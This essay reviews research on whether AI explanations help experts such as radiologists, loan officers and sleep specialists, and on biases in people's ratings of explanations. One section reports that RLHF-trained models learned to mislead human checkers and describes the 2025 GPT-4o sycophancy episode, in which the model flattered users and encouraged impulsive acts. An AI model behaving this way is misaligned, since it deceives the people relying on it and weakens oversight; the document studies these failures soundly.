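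Spitzer and colleagues tried two ways of accounting for differences in how often the AI's output was correct in each format. In a statistical model that adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, the chain of thought still came out ahead. But when they kept only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, its advantage disappeared. On those cases, the chain-of-thought group scored 94.0%, the list group 95.8% and the standard group 89.6%. Scores that high leave little room for one format to beat another, so this doesn't prove that the reasoning was useless. In a separate analysis that adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills, the chain of thought's advantage over the standard format was still 7.0 points but no longer statistically significant.

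Xu and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment. They took all the diagnoses from one classifier, so the diagnosis for each case stayed fixed and only the text around it varied.

### Why the two results may differ

The experiments differed in almost every way that could affect how useful an explanation is.

| | Xu's physicians | Spitzer's radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Generalists judging skin disease | Specialists judging scans |
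| Material | A photograph | A short case description and one or two scans |
| Source of the diagnosis | One classifier for all formats | GPT-4, asked separately for each format |
| Written explanation | Brief bullet points | About 190 words of reasoning |
| Comparison format | Prediction and confidence | Diagnosis in about 60 words |

Expertise is the most obvious difference. A radiologist who reads that liver masses and enlarged lymph nodes suggest a spreading cancer knows whether this is true and what else could cause them, but a family doctor who reads that a rash has the typical shape of a rare skin disease may not be able to judge the claim. Specialists in the skin study also did better on average with explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists reached a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with an AI's prediction and 82.7%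 with explanations added, though results varied: 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

But expertise can't fully explain the results. In Xu's study, people with less knowledge gained the most from written reasons, as long as the AI was right. If knowledge were what made reasons useful, lay people should have gained the least. It seems more likely that reasons persuade readers who can't judge them and inform readers who can. Generalists assessing skin conditions may fall between these two groups, knowing enough to be wary of a fluent explanation but not enough to test it.

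Whether an explanation helps also depends on the material it describes. Spitzer's radiologists could check each step of the reasoning against a written case, such as a statement that the patient had been blind in one eye for years. In Xu's study, the explanations described a photograph, and whether something in a photograph is "irregular" is a matter of judgement. Similarly, Cohen and colleagues found that students benefited from written explanations of logic questions but not of visual puzzles.

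The explanations were also produced differently. GPT-4V received a diagnosis and had to justify it, even when the image suggested a different one. Spitzer's GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning before giving its own diagnosis. This doesn't guarantee that the text accurately described how the model reached its diagnosis, but the reasoning could change the answer, and the model was right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step.

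The two results may also be compatible. The 8-point disadvantage of written reasons among Xu's physicians was not statistically significant, and its 95% interval runs from a loss of 20.7 points to a gain of 4.4. The interval for Spitzer's chain of thought, compared with the standard format, runs from a gain of 0.3 points to a gain of 14.2. A true benefit of 2 or 3 points would be consistent with both. The tasks are too different to combine the figures properly, but the overlap is a good reason not to build a theory on the difference between the two results.

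Neither study found that written reasons helped doctors reject the AI's errors more than a bare or brief answer did. In Xu's study, accuracy on cases where the AI was wrong barely changed in any format. In Spitzer's study, radiologists followed about three in ten wrong diagnoses with either format. The studies differ on how much the reasons helped when the AI was right.

### When the AI is seldom wrong

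Both experiments used versions of GPT-4 from early 2024. The AI was wrong about a fifth or a sixth of the time in Xu's experiment, and about a fifth to a third of the time in Spitzer's. Current models make fewer mistakes, which would change the overall results even if people behaved as before.

The figures in Xu's table imply that written reasons improve lay people's accuracy more than a bare prediction does whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. If the AI were right 95% of the time, written reasons would raise their accuracy by about 12 points (0.95 × 13.4 − 0.05 × 21.1) and a bare prediction by about 7. The average benefit of a persuasive explanation grows as the AI improves, but the people who receive one of the remaining wrong answers are no safer than before.

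The balance between the two kinds of error shifts for radiologists. Spitzer's chain-of-thought group followed about 91% of right advice and about 30% of wrong advice.

| In 100 cases | AI right in 80 | AI right in 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers followed | 6 | 1.5 |
| Right answers rejected | 7 | 8.5 |

With the better AI, clinicians rejecting right answers becomes a much bigger problem than clinicians accepting wrong ones. As with Microsoft's diagnostic system, explanations could then help a lot just by persuading clinicians to accept the AI's answers. The experiments found this kind of help most often.

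But people will probably check the AI less as its errors become rarer, as Vasconcelos and colleagues' cost-benefit account predicts. In the extreme case, radiologists would follow all 5 of the better AI's wrong answers in 100 cases. That is slightly fewer than the 6 they follow now, so patients as a group would be no worse off, but radiologists would no longer catch any of the AI's mistakes.

Xu and colleagues found that people did better than the AI on pictures with unusual symptoms or distracting features, while the AI did better when the signs of disease were subtle. If newer models learn to handle the unusual pictures, the remaining errors could be ones that doctors can't see either, even with an explanation.

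Rare errors are also harder to study. If an AI is right 98% of the time, a doctor who judges 20 cases will on average see fewer than one mistake. Researchers can plant errors, as Jabbour, Qazi and their colleagues did, but then participants see far more errors than they would at work. Someone who has just caught two mistakes in an hour is likely to read the next explanation more sceptically than a doctor who hasn't seen one for weeks.

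## Do experts' ratings show which explanations help them?

When an AI is rarely wrong, researchers get few chances to see whether an explanation helps experts catch its mistakes. Ratings avoid this problem. A credit officer can rate the explanation on every file, even though nobody will learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid. But ratings are a good way to choose between two designs only if experts give the higher rating to the design that helps them more.

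### Reasons to ask the experts

Experts notice faults that a developer would miss. A kidney specialist knows which blood test should be on the list, and a credit officer knows which figures the bank often gets wrong. Experts may also refuse to use a tool they dislike. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* that an explanation can fail in practice for this reason, even if it benefits people.

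Developers often use automatic scores instead of asking people, but these can be poor substitutes. Schuff and colleagues studied systems that answer questions from Wikipedia and pick out the sentences that support each answer. A public leaderboard ranks the systems by how closely their answers and sentences match the ones human annotators chose. The researchers had 75 online participants rate the output of ten of these systems and five artificial ones, then compared the rankings from the automatic scores with those from the ratings. Most of the correlations were below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

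The correlation for the score that decides the ranking fell from moderately positive among earlier systems to negative among some later ones. Schuff and colleagues suggest that developers had been building systems to score well, which made the score a worse guide to what people found helpful. Ten systems are too few to be sure of the trend.

### What the questionnaires ask

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, proposed two instruments. Independent judges who did not build the system use a goodness checklist to assess an explanation, while users fill in the Explanation Satisfaction Scale after working with the system. The scale is designed to measure satisfaction, which Hoffman and colleagues define as how far users feel that they understand the AI.

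*Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2019) adapted a popular usability questionnaire into the System Causability Scale. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) developed a scale for how well people feel they can predict what a system will do.

| Instrument | Who answers | Sample items, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Goodness checklist | Independent judges | Is the explanation detailed enough? Is it complete? |
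| Explanation Satisfaction Scale | Users | The explanation is satisfying. It has enough detail. |
| System Causability Scale | Users | The data covered all the relevant causes. I understood the explanations without help. I could change the level of detail. |
| Perceived predictability scale | Users | The system behaves predictably. I have seen enough of its answers to predict it. I can tell why it decides as it does. |

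The System Causability Scale has ten statements, each rated from 1 to 5. The score is the total divided by 50, so a neutral rating on every statement gives 0.6. Holzinger and colleagues illustrate it with one doctor's ratings of the Framingham Risk Tool, which estimates a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease from facts such as age, cholesterol and smoking. The doctor's ratings totaled 43, for a score of 0.86. One of the three lowest ratings was a 3 for whether the data covered all the relevant causes.

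A high total can hide a serious fault. Suppose an officer gives a loan tool the lowest mark on that same statement, because the tool ignores debt, and full marks on the other nine. The tool would score 0.92, higher than the Framingham tool. Developers who use the scale should read the separate answers as well as the total.

### Reliable and valid

A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results, for instance if different raters agree. It is valid if it measures what people use it to measure. Suppose ten credit officers all give top marks to an explanation that leaves out the debt. Their ratings are reliable, and they may be valid evidence that officers find the explanation easy to read, but not that it is faithful.

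Researchers often report a different kind of reliability, which is whether people answer the different items on a scale consistently. The predictability scale scored 0.96 out of 1 on this measure in its first test with 200 people. That means someone who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the rest, but it doesn't show that two people would give the same system the same rating. The three dermatologists in Xu and colleagues' study agreed only moderately when they rated the same explanations.

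Validity takes more work to establish. One step is to ask specialists whether each item belongs on the scale. *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (2025) did this for an Italian version of the System Causability Scale, then dropped one of the ten items and reworded three. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024) notes that the original scale was validated only in one small pilot study in medicine.

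A harder test compares people's ratings with what they can do. Schuff and colleagues tried this with a simple program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up a score for each word. Another 200 people studied 20 examples, predicted the program's labels for new sentences and filled in the predictability scale. Their ratings had almost no correlation with the accuracy of their predictions (0.05). However, in a more flexible analysis that adjusted for trust and other factors, people who gave higher ratings predicted somewhat better.

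But when the researchers added random noise to the program, people's predictions became much worse while their ratings stayed about the same. People who saw the word scores as a heat map felt more able to predict the program than people who saw the same scores as a bar chart, but they predicted no better. The heat map group also trusted the program less, so a developer would choose a different display depending on whether they used the predictability ratings or the trust ratings.

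### Satisfied, but no better at the task

In the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, most people preferred the ingredient list, but they caught more of the AI's mistakes when shown similar plates. Their ratings also didn't predict how well they did. The ingredient list did contain useful information. Two more recent studies tested whether people would give lower ratings to explanations that contained none.

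Shymanski, Brue and Sen (*Beyond Satisfaction*, 2025) asked 189 lay people to choose the best age for imaginary Americans to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. Starting later brings larger monthly payments but fewer of them. Participants practised on ten cases and were told the best age after each. One group received no explanation, while a second read an empty one, for example that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most money. A third read a useful explanation, for example that this person would live a long time and so should wait for the larger payments. Everyone then took a test of ten new cases without explanations.

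| Explanation during practice | Average error in practice | Average error in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 years | 2.87 years |
| Empty | 3.36 years | 3.05 years |
| Useful | 2.95 years | 2.52 years |

People who had read useful explanations did reliably better in the test than those who had read empty ones. Their lead over the group with no explanations was reliable when measured by the bonus participants earned, but not by average error.

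The two groups that read explanations were about equally satisfied with the AI, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than half a point on a seven-point scale. To the researchers' surprise, participants who read the empty explanations were no more satisfied with the practice session than those who read no explanations.

Ratings may depend on how the question is worded. The items on satisfaction with the AI were mostly about whether people had enjoyed working with it. On other items, about whether the explanations had helped people understand the cases, the useful explanations scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher. With 63 people in each group, this difference could be due to chance, but a larger study might confirm it.

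People who made smaller errors in the test rated the practice session and the helpfulness of the explanations higher. This may be because they saw their error after every test case, so they knew how well they had done before answering the questionnaire. A credit officer rating an explanation rarely knows this.

In an earlier study, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), the same team taught people two chess tactics. The empty explanations were sentences like "This move is the most advantageous", while the useful ones named the tactic, such as using a pawn to attack the king and a rook at once. The group given useful explanations again did better on the test puzzles than the group given empty ones, but not reliably better than the group given none. Satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the three groups. The puzzle result is weaker evidence because the researchers discarded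 163 of the 371 test attempts as unfinished, too slow or full of mistakes.

Participants in both studies were lay people learning an unfamiliar task, and someone who doesn't know the subject may not recognise an empty explanation. Shymanski and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that experts' ratings are more informative.

### Hospital staff who liked the reasons

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested an AI tool with 16 staff at a German hospital, 12 of whom plan their ward's shifts. The tool suggested six changes to a shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off, and participants accepted or declined each one. They did this once with a short reason under each suggestion, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and once without. They wore glasses that recorded where they looked.

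| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing time spent on the suggestions (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Viewing time spent on the shift plan (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Suggestions accepted, out of six (average) | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence, out of seven (average) | 5.69 | 5.75 |

The researchers classed 32 of the staff's 49 comments about the explanations as positive and only four as negative, and five people said the explanations made them more willing to follow the advice. But the group accepted almost the same number of suggestions with or without them. Questionnaires on trust, user experience and explanation quality, completed after each version, showed no reliable difference either.

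Rollwagen and colleagues think the reasons reassured people, who then spent less of their time checking the plan. That is plausible, but the study didn't measure whether the suggestions were good. The reasons could have helped participants accept better suggestions and decline worse ones without changing the total number accepted. The reasons were also very short, and three people never noticed them. The study therefore shows that what staff said about the explanations was a poor guide to how much advice they would accept, but it doesn't show whether the explanations improved the schedules.

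### Sleep experts and two different answers

In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), ratings and performance seem at first to agree. Eight professionals marked arousals, brief disturbances of sleep, in patients' overnight recordings. Doctors count arousals to diagnose sleep disorders. An AI suggested where the arousals were, either from the start or as a check after the expert had marked the recording alone. In half of the sessions, it also showed its confidence and which signals had influenced each suggestion.

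The experts preferred having explanations. On a ten-point scale, they rated the AI's usefulness at 9.0 with explanations and 7.4 without, and their trust in it at 8.8 with explanations and 7.3 without. Kraft and colleagues report that explanations also improved performance by 18% on average, and by 30% when the AI served as a check.

The researchers calculated those percentages by dividing each expert's F1 score by the F1 score the AI got alone on the same recording. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and rises when people find more of the true arousals and make fewer false marks.

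| | Experts with AI | AI alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start, no explanations | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| From the start, explanations | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| As a check, no explanations | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| As a check, explanations | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

Each of the four conditions used a different patient's recording, and the AI happened to do worse on the two recordings with explanations. Its lower scores raised the ratio, which divides the experts' score by the AI's. When the experts had the AI from the start, the ratio was higher with explanations than without, even though their own score was lower. The difference between the recordings could account for much of the apparent benefit.

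The result also depends on who decides what counts as an arousal. The table scores the experts against the marks of the clinicians whose work had trained the AI, and by that standard they improved with the AI's help. But they scored 0.57 both with and without the AI when the researchers compared them with a consensus built from the participants' own unaided marks and those of the original clinicians. Experts disagree a great deal about arousals, so neither standard is clearly right.

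Six of the eight experts wanted the AI's suggestions from the start. But the experts' arousal counts were closer to the original clinicians' when they used the AI afterwards as a check, although here too the recordings differed. Checking afterwards took about twice as long, so the experts' preference may have been sensible for routine work.

### What a rating can settle

Experts are good judges of whether a display is hard to read. Rollwagen and colleagues also had hospital staff read forecasts of how many nurses a ward would need, drawn as a line inside a shaded band that was wider where the forecast was less certain. When asked which days had the most or least certain forecasts, many people looked for the band's highest or lowest point instead of its width, and so picked the wrong days. This problem did not show up in the general questionnaires, but it did in the comments, where one participant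 asked what the difference was between the forecast and its uncertainty.

Complaints that a chart is confusing are better evidence than praise for its clarity, because people who complain have almost certainly been confused, while those who call it clear may have misread it. All eight sleep experts said they understood the explanations completely, but the study didn't test whether they did. A developer can test understanding by asking people to read a value off the screen or say what a colour means.

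Experts can also say what is missing. Shift planners pointed out that a good plan must consider colleagues' wishes, which the AI's suggestions ignored. A sleep expert noticed that the AI had marked arousals while the patient was awake, although the guidelines allow them only during sleep. But experts can't point out everything. A credit officer will notice if a debt is missing from the list, but won't know if the model also relied on something not shown on the screen.

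Experts' opinions also carry weight on whether a tool fits into their working day. Four of the sleep experts wanted the AI to make fewer doubtful suggestions, because deleting false ones slowed them down. Six thought it marked too wide a stretch of the recording around each arousal. A developer could act on both complaints, and a study that measured only accuracy might have missed them.

Using such comments as evidence takes care. In the nurse-scheduling study, four researchers independently sorted the same interviews into themes, but their agreement fell short of the level they had set. It was still too low after they revised the categories, so they settled the differences together.

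Ratings measure plausibility, so they can't establish that an explanation is faithful. Schuff and colleagues (2022) illustrate this by imagining that someone replaces the model but keeps the explanation. If a bank did this, its officers would have no reason to change their ratings, even though the explanation no longer described how the model decides.

Ratings can't show that decisions have improved either, because people may notice what an AI gets right and overlook what it gets wrong. One of the sleep experts said the AI had marked 95% of arousals correctly. On the two recordings with a consensus, the AI did find 73 of the 76 arousals, but it also marked 137 places where, by consensus, there were none. After going through its suggestions, this expert had found 19 more real arousals and added 80 false ones.

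## How bias enters ratings of explanations

Suppose a credit officer rates the explanation of a refused loan two out of five. The explanation may have left something out. But the officer may also have wanted to grant the loan, may think the bank worries too much about debt, or may dislike long paragraphs. The rating alone doesn't show which of these reasons lowered it, and averaging hundreds of ratings doesn't separate them either.

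### Reasons that match what people already think

Psychologists often study belief bias with short arguments, such as "All birds are animals, and no animals can fly, so no birds can fly." It is valid, but people call it invalid more often than the same argument about cats, which has a believable conclusion. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, add that people rely more on their beliefs when they are short of time, as a busy officer usually is.

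González and colleagues tested whether prior beliefs could change which explanation method seems best. Their models answered questions about Wikipedia passages by picking out a few words from them. Two explanation methods, gradients and integrated gradients, each highlighted the ten words that had most influenced the answer. In one experiment, 123 people tried to predict a model's answers. In another, 48 people compared the highlights from two models and chose the model they thought would do better in real use.

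One model was fairly accurate, so people could often predict its answer by working out the right one. The researchers trained another model to find the question's last word in the passage and give that word as its answer. People could predict its answers only by ignoring what they thought the right answer was.

| Correct responses | Integrated gradients | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the accurate model | 84% | 79% |
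| Predicting the bad model | 58% | 69% |
| Telling the accurate model from the bad one | 95% | 89% |
| Telling the accurate model from a middling one | 52% | 85% |

A researcher would have picked integrated gradients after testing only the accurate model, but gradients after testing only the bad one. In the last comparison, people who saw integrated gradients did little better than chance. Half of their comments were complaints that the highlighted words were irrelevant, compared with about 15% for gradients. Yet González and colleagues acknowledge that those words may have shown more faithfully what the models were doing.

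Belief bias may not explain the whole reversal, because one method could suit one model better. The participants also made predictions and choices rather than giving ratings. But ratings are even less protected against belief bias, because nobody tells raters afterwards that they were wrong.

Prior beliefs also affect whether people accept an AI's answer. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) asked people to judge from someone's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000, with help from a simulated AI. Seventy participants believed that income rises with both age and education, and that education matters more. If the AI predicted a high income for a 24-year-old with a master's degree, for example, highlighting the degree fitted their beliefs, but highlighting the person's youth did not. Participants agreed with such predictions 91%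 of the time when the highlight fitted their beliefs and 84% when it didn't. The predictions were the same, so the difference came from the highlight, which changed only about one decision in 14.

In Ahn and Alikhani's *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), 698 lay people imagined receiving a decision, such as a refused loan, a diagnosis or a film recommendation, and ranked six ways of explaining it. In their comments, 135 said that a particular factor had swayed them. For example, one person who read about the loan wrote that "income matters". Such comments were rarest in the medical scenarios, perhaps because lay people have fewer opinions about what causes heart disease. Doctors have many, so belief bias could affect their ratings more, although their beliefs are also more likely to be correct.

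In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) report noticing the bias in themselves while preparing an experiment. As they looked through heat maps that marked the words behind a language model's answers, they thought a map was good when it marked the words they would have marked, and felt frustrated when it didn't.

Similarly, their participants rated highlights made by other people as more helpful than highlights calculated from the model, by 1.2 points out of 5 in one comparison, even though they believed an AI had produced them all. The human highlights contained no information about any model, because the people who made them were explaining their own answers. But participants also answered the questions faster with the human highlights than with integrated gradients, so their preference may have been partly sensible.

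### Marks for the answer

Raters may also be rating the AI's answer when they think they are rating its explanation. In an experiment by Pafla and colleagues, each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones, with explanations that always supported the answer given. Participants rated the explanations as better and more helpful when the answer was right. Whether the answer was right affected their ratings far more than the type of explanation did. Nobody told participants which answers were right. They could check the text, but they still accepted 48% of the wrong answers.

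In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern and considered it useful. They wanted people to teach a model by correcting it. Twelve online workers saw the model's predictions of whether various people earned more than $80,000, each with a feature attribution. For each one, the workers gave their own answer and rated the model's reasons. On average, they gave higher ratings when the prediction was right, so Ghai and colleagues concluded that a model could learn from the ratings.

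That helps someone find wrong predictions, but it can mislead someone comparing explanations. Suppose officers give explanations of right answers an average rating of 4 and explanations of wrong answers an average of 3. If the bank replaces a model that is right 70% of the time with one that is right 90% of the time, the average rating rises from 3.7 to 3.9, even if the explanations are no better.

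Ghai and colleagues also checked whether the ratings added any information to the workers' own answers. When workers rejected a prediction, they tended to rate its reasons higher if the model was right. They may have sensed that the model had a point, but with 12 people the difference could be chance. When workers accepted a prediction, their ratings showed no such difference, so the ratings did not help detect overreliance.

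### Length and polish

A longer explanation can persuade people without giving them useful information. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues asked people to judge how likely a language model's answers were to be right. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, even when those answers were no more accurate.

Ahn and Alikhani's participants rated the fullest of the six explanations highest for detail, clarity, usefulness and trust, although they found it hard to pick out the important parts. This isn't necessarily a bias, since the full explanation did contain more information. When the loan was refused, however, participants preferred to hear what would have got them the loan, or how they differed from someone who was approved.

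Longer explanations sometimes get lower ratings. In a study by Pafla and colleagues, participants trusted the AI less when its explanations were written by ChatGPT than when they were short extracts from the text. The researchers suggest that the wordier explanations took more effort to read, or seemed to leave more room for deception. Each group had only about 15 people, and the explanations differed in more than length. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that longer explanations always get higher ratings, and not to correct for length by subtracting a fixed amount.

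Technical language can also raise ratings, as irrelevant neuroscience did among the novices in Weisberg and colleagues' experiment. A language model can easily add technical vocabulary to any explanation.

### Who leaves a rating

In a workplace, most ratings are optional. Suppose 100 officers use a loan tool, and 80 are content with its explanations while 20 are unhappy. If half of the unhappy officers leave a rating but only one in ten of the content ones do, the bank receives 10 bad ratings and 8 good ones, and would wrongly conclude that most officers dislike the explanations. If the unhappy officers then stop using the tool, the bad ratings stop too, and the explanations seem to have improved.

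In Ghai and colleagues' study, workers could add a comment to each of 480 ratings. They did so only 258 times, and 45% of those comments had too little detail to be useful, so only about 30% of the ratings came with a useful comment. Many of these were about factors that had surprised people, such as the weight the model gave to being married. Someone who read only the comments would learn much less about the explanations that people found unremarkable than about what looked odd to them.

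Optional comments can therefore be good for finding faults but a poor measure of how common those faults are. The study doesn't show whether people who comment often would also give different ratings from people who seldom comment. A bank could find out by asking randomly chosen officers to rate explanations and comparing their ratings with unprompted ones.

### When the rating becomes the target

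Biased ratings do more damage when developers train a model on them. Suppose the bank's text generator writes two explanations for each refusal. Both cite the missed payments, but the first also cites the debt and the second also cites the short time in the job. If officers give the second higher marks because it reads like their own write-ups, training makes the generator more likely to write that way. After enough rounds, it may hardly mention debt, even when debt decided the case. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training rewards whatever raises the marks.

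Wen and colleagues showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models on people's judgements, can make errors harder to spot. After the training, the models were better at convincing people that their answers were right, but no better at the tasks. When people had a few minutes to check each answer, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and by 18 for computer programs. The models are now old, but any reward that depends on people's approval creates the same incentive.

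OpenAI had a related problem with ChatGPT. In April 2025 it updated the GPT-4o model and began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how ratings contributed. During training, the model wrote responses, several reward signals scored them, and OpenAI adjusted the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a new signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI still thought this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable responses, so the signal probably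 made the sycophancy worse.

The thumbs data were one of several causes. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not publish an experiment separating their effects, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the problem came from the ratings.

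The decision to release the update is just as relevant to anyone who chooses explanations by their ratings. The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, though they were mostly worried about its tone. None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy directly. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and said it should have paid more attention to the testers.

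The experts' judgement was still useful, because they had noticed something that didn't show up in the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or the tests, even though they couldn't say exactly what it was. A bank that replaced its officers' comments with an average score could lose the same kind of warning.

The GPT-4o case involved general chat responses. A model has less room to flatter when it explains a decision, but it can still give experts the reasons they hoped to see. Lopez and colleagues found that some models abandon a correct diagnosis when a clinician argues for a wrong one, and training on clinicians' approval could strengthen that tendency.

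### When an expert says the reason is wrong

Researchers shouldn't necessarily try to remove belief bias from experts' ratings, because experts' beliefs include most of what makes them experts. For example, a kidney specialist might give an explanation the lowest mark because it attributes a patient's lower risk of death to failing kidneys. That mark could reflect bias or be a valid warning.

In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) argue that developers should not choose or train explanation methods for plausibility. The practice is common, and they cite a review of 181 papers that introduced a new explanation method and tested it numerically, where 68 used plausibility as a measure, more than used any other. Researchers typically assess it by checking how closely the method's highlights overlap with those a person would make.

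Jin, Li and Hamarneh compare an explanation method to a telescope, which is meant to show what is there, so developers should check the method's output against the model rather than against a doctor's reasons. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) notes that even an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in an image, can produce a plausible picture.

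They also object that more plausible explanations make wrong answers more convincing. If a developer keeps the same model but picks the explanation method experts find most plausible, explanations of the model's mistakes are likely to become more plausible too. They cite an experiment in which such explanations increased 47 law students' trust in an unfair model for bail decisions.

They support this with a proof about complementary performance. Suppose a doctor accepts the AI's answer when the explanation seems plausible and otherwise uses their own. If explanations are just as plausible for wrong answers as for right ones, then:

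accuracy together = share accepted × AI's accuracy + share rejected × doctor's accuracy

This is a weighted average, so it can't be higher than the better of the two. With an AI that is right 80% of the time and a doctor who is right 70% of the time, accepting 90% of the AI's answers gives 79% accuracy. Now suppose that wrong answers come with less plausible reasons, so the doctor accepts 95% of the right answers and only half of the wrong ones. If the doctor is still right about 70% of the cases they reject, accuracy rises to about 86%, higher than either alone.

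The proof assumes that plausibility alone decides whether the doctor accepts an answer. A real doctor may reject an answer because of something in the patient's notes, which could improve the result regardless of the explanation. Still, explanation methods often fall short of what the proof requires. An earlier study by the same researchers found no reliable link between plausible explanations and right answers in two medical imaging tasks. Another study tested 16 explanation methods on brain scans and found a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between plausibility and the quality of the model's answer.

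Jacovi and Goldberg add an ethical objection in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). They argue that people ask for an explanation to understand a decision, but a system built to be plausible serves to persuade them that the decision is right.

Others think plausibility should remain a criterion. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) includes it because explanations that fit people's expectations are easier to interpret and accept. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that people can't make sense of an explanation unless it is plausible.

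Jin, Li and Hamarneh give a good counterexample to that. A model labels a photograph as a bee, and the explanation, given in words, is that the model relied on the flower the insect was sitting on. This is a poor reason for calling something a bee, but anyone can understand it. They will also realise that the model may call a fly on a flower a bee.

A better argument for asking experts about plausibility, which the example also supports, is that an implausible reason can expose a faulty model. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) notes that an unreasonable explanation may mean either that the model processes information badly or that the explanation method is at fault. Jin, Li and Hamarneh accept that implausible explanations can help people detect biases and would use plausibility for that purpose, but they object to treating it as the goal.

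The specialist's low mark could therefore have at least three causes:

- The model is sound, and the explanation misdescribes it.
- The explanation is faithful, and the model has learned something false or dangerous.
- The explanation is faithful and the model is right, because it has found a pattern that the specialist doesn't know about.

In the first two cases, the low mark is a valid warning. "Savings, plus four" was an example of the second, and an officer who gave it full marks would have been doing the job badly. Only in the third case has the specialist's belief misled them, and even then it was reasonable to object.

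Chen and colleagues describe an example of the third case. A model for spotting fake hotel reviews treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake. The hotels were all in Chicago, and people who invent a review are less likely to mention details such as a street or neighbourhood. The clue was real, at least in those data, but most readers would dismiss it as nonsense, and a rating based on common sense would have counted against it.

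Experts may also disagree about which reasons are acceptable. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that judgements of plausibility depend on the rater's expertise and background, and that a case may have several valid explanations. Kidney specialists could rate a tool highly and family doctors could rate it poorly, even if neither group is biased.

A single mark isn't enough to distinguish these cases. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) reports the view that checking whether an explanation looks reasonable tests the model's accuracy, not the explanation's faithfulness. That is true only if the explanation is already known to be faithful, because otherwise the specialist may be objecting to something the model never did. Someone has to test the explanation against the model, then compare the disputed pattern with real patients' outcomes. Unlike the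 mark alone, the specialist's written objection shows them where to start.

It also matters whether developers respond to a low rating by improving the model or by improving the explanation, a distinction Jin, Li and Hamarneh make. If officers' complaints lead the bank to retrain its model so that savings no longer raise the predicted risk, the explanations become more plausible because the model has become more sensible. The bank could get the same rise in ratings by switching to an explanation method that leaves savings out. The model would then make the same mistakes, but officers would no longer be able to see why.

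## Can ratings be used in evaluation without their biases?

An average rating doesn't show whether a bank has fixed its model's faults or hidden them. One response is to discard ratings and measure only decisions. Another is to keep the ratings and correct them, through better questions or statistics. A third is to ask experts exactly what is wrong with an explanation instead of asking them for a score.

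Discarding ratings makes sense when a study can measure decisions well, but measuring them well is expensive. Suppose loan officers decide correctly in 68% of cases with one interface and 72% with another. A study needs about 2,050 decisions with each interface to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Researchers must also establish the right answer for every case, either by waiting years to see who repays or by paying a panel to investigate each file. Ratings are far cheaper, so it is worth finding out how much of their bias can be removed.

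### Better questions

A rater's overall impression tends to influence their marks for specific properties, which psychologists call a halo effect. Asking about each property separately gives the rater at least a chance to judge it on its own. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants ranked several versions of an explanation on five criteria. One version came first for helpfulness, coverage and avoiding repetition, and a different one for consistency and overall quality. A single overall mark would not have shown this difference. But the participants hardly agreed with each other. On helpfulness, their agreement was below 0.08 in all four sets of explanations, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings.

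Some questions are less affected by the rater's temperament. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) analysed reviewers' scores for recordings of an AI agent at work. Some reviewers were harsher than others on matters of degree, such as whether a pause was too long, but they barely differed on events, such as whether the video froze. "Does the explanation mention the missed payments?" is therefore probably a safer question than "Is the explanation detailed enough?", though questions of this kind can only catch omissions that somebody has thought of.

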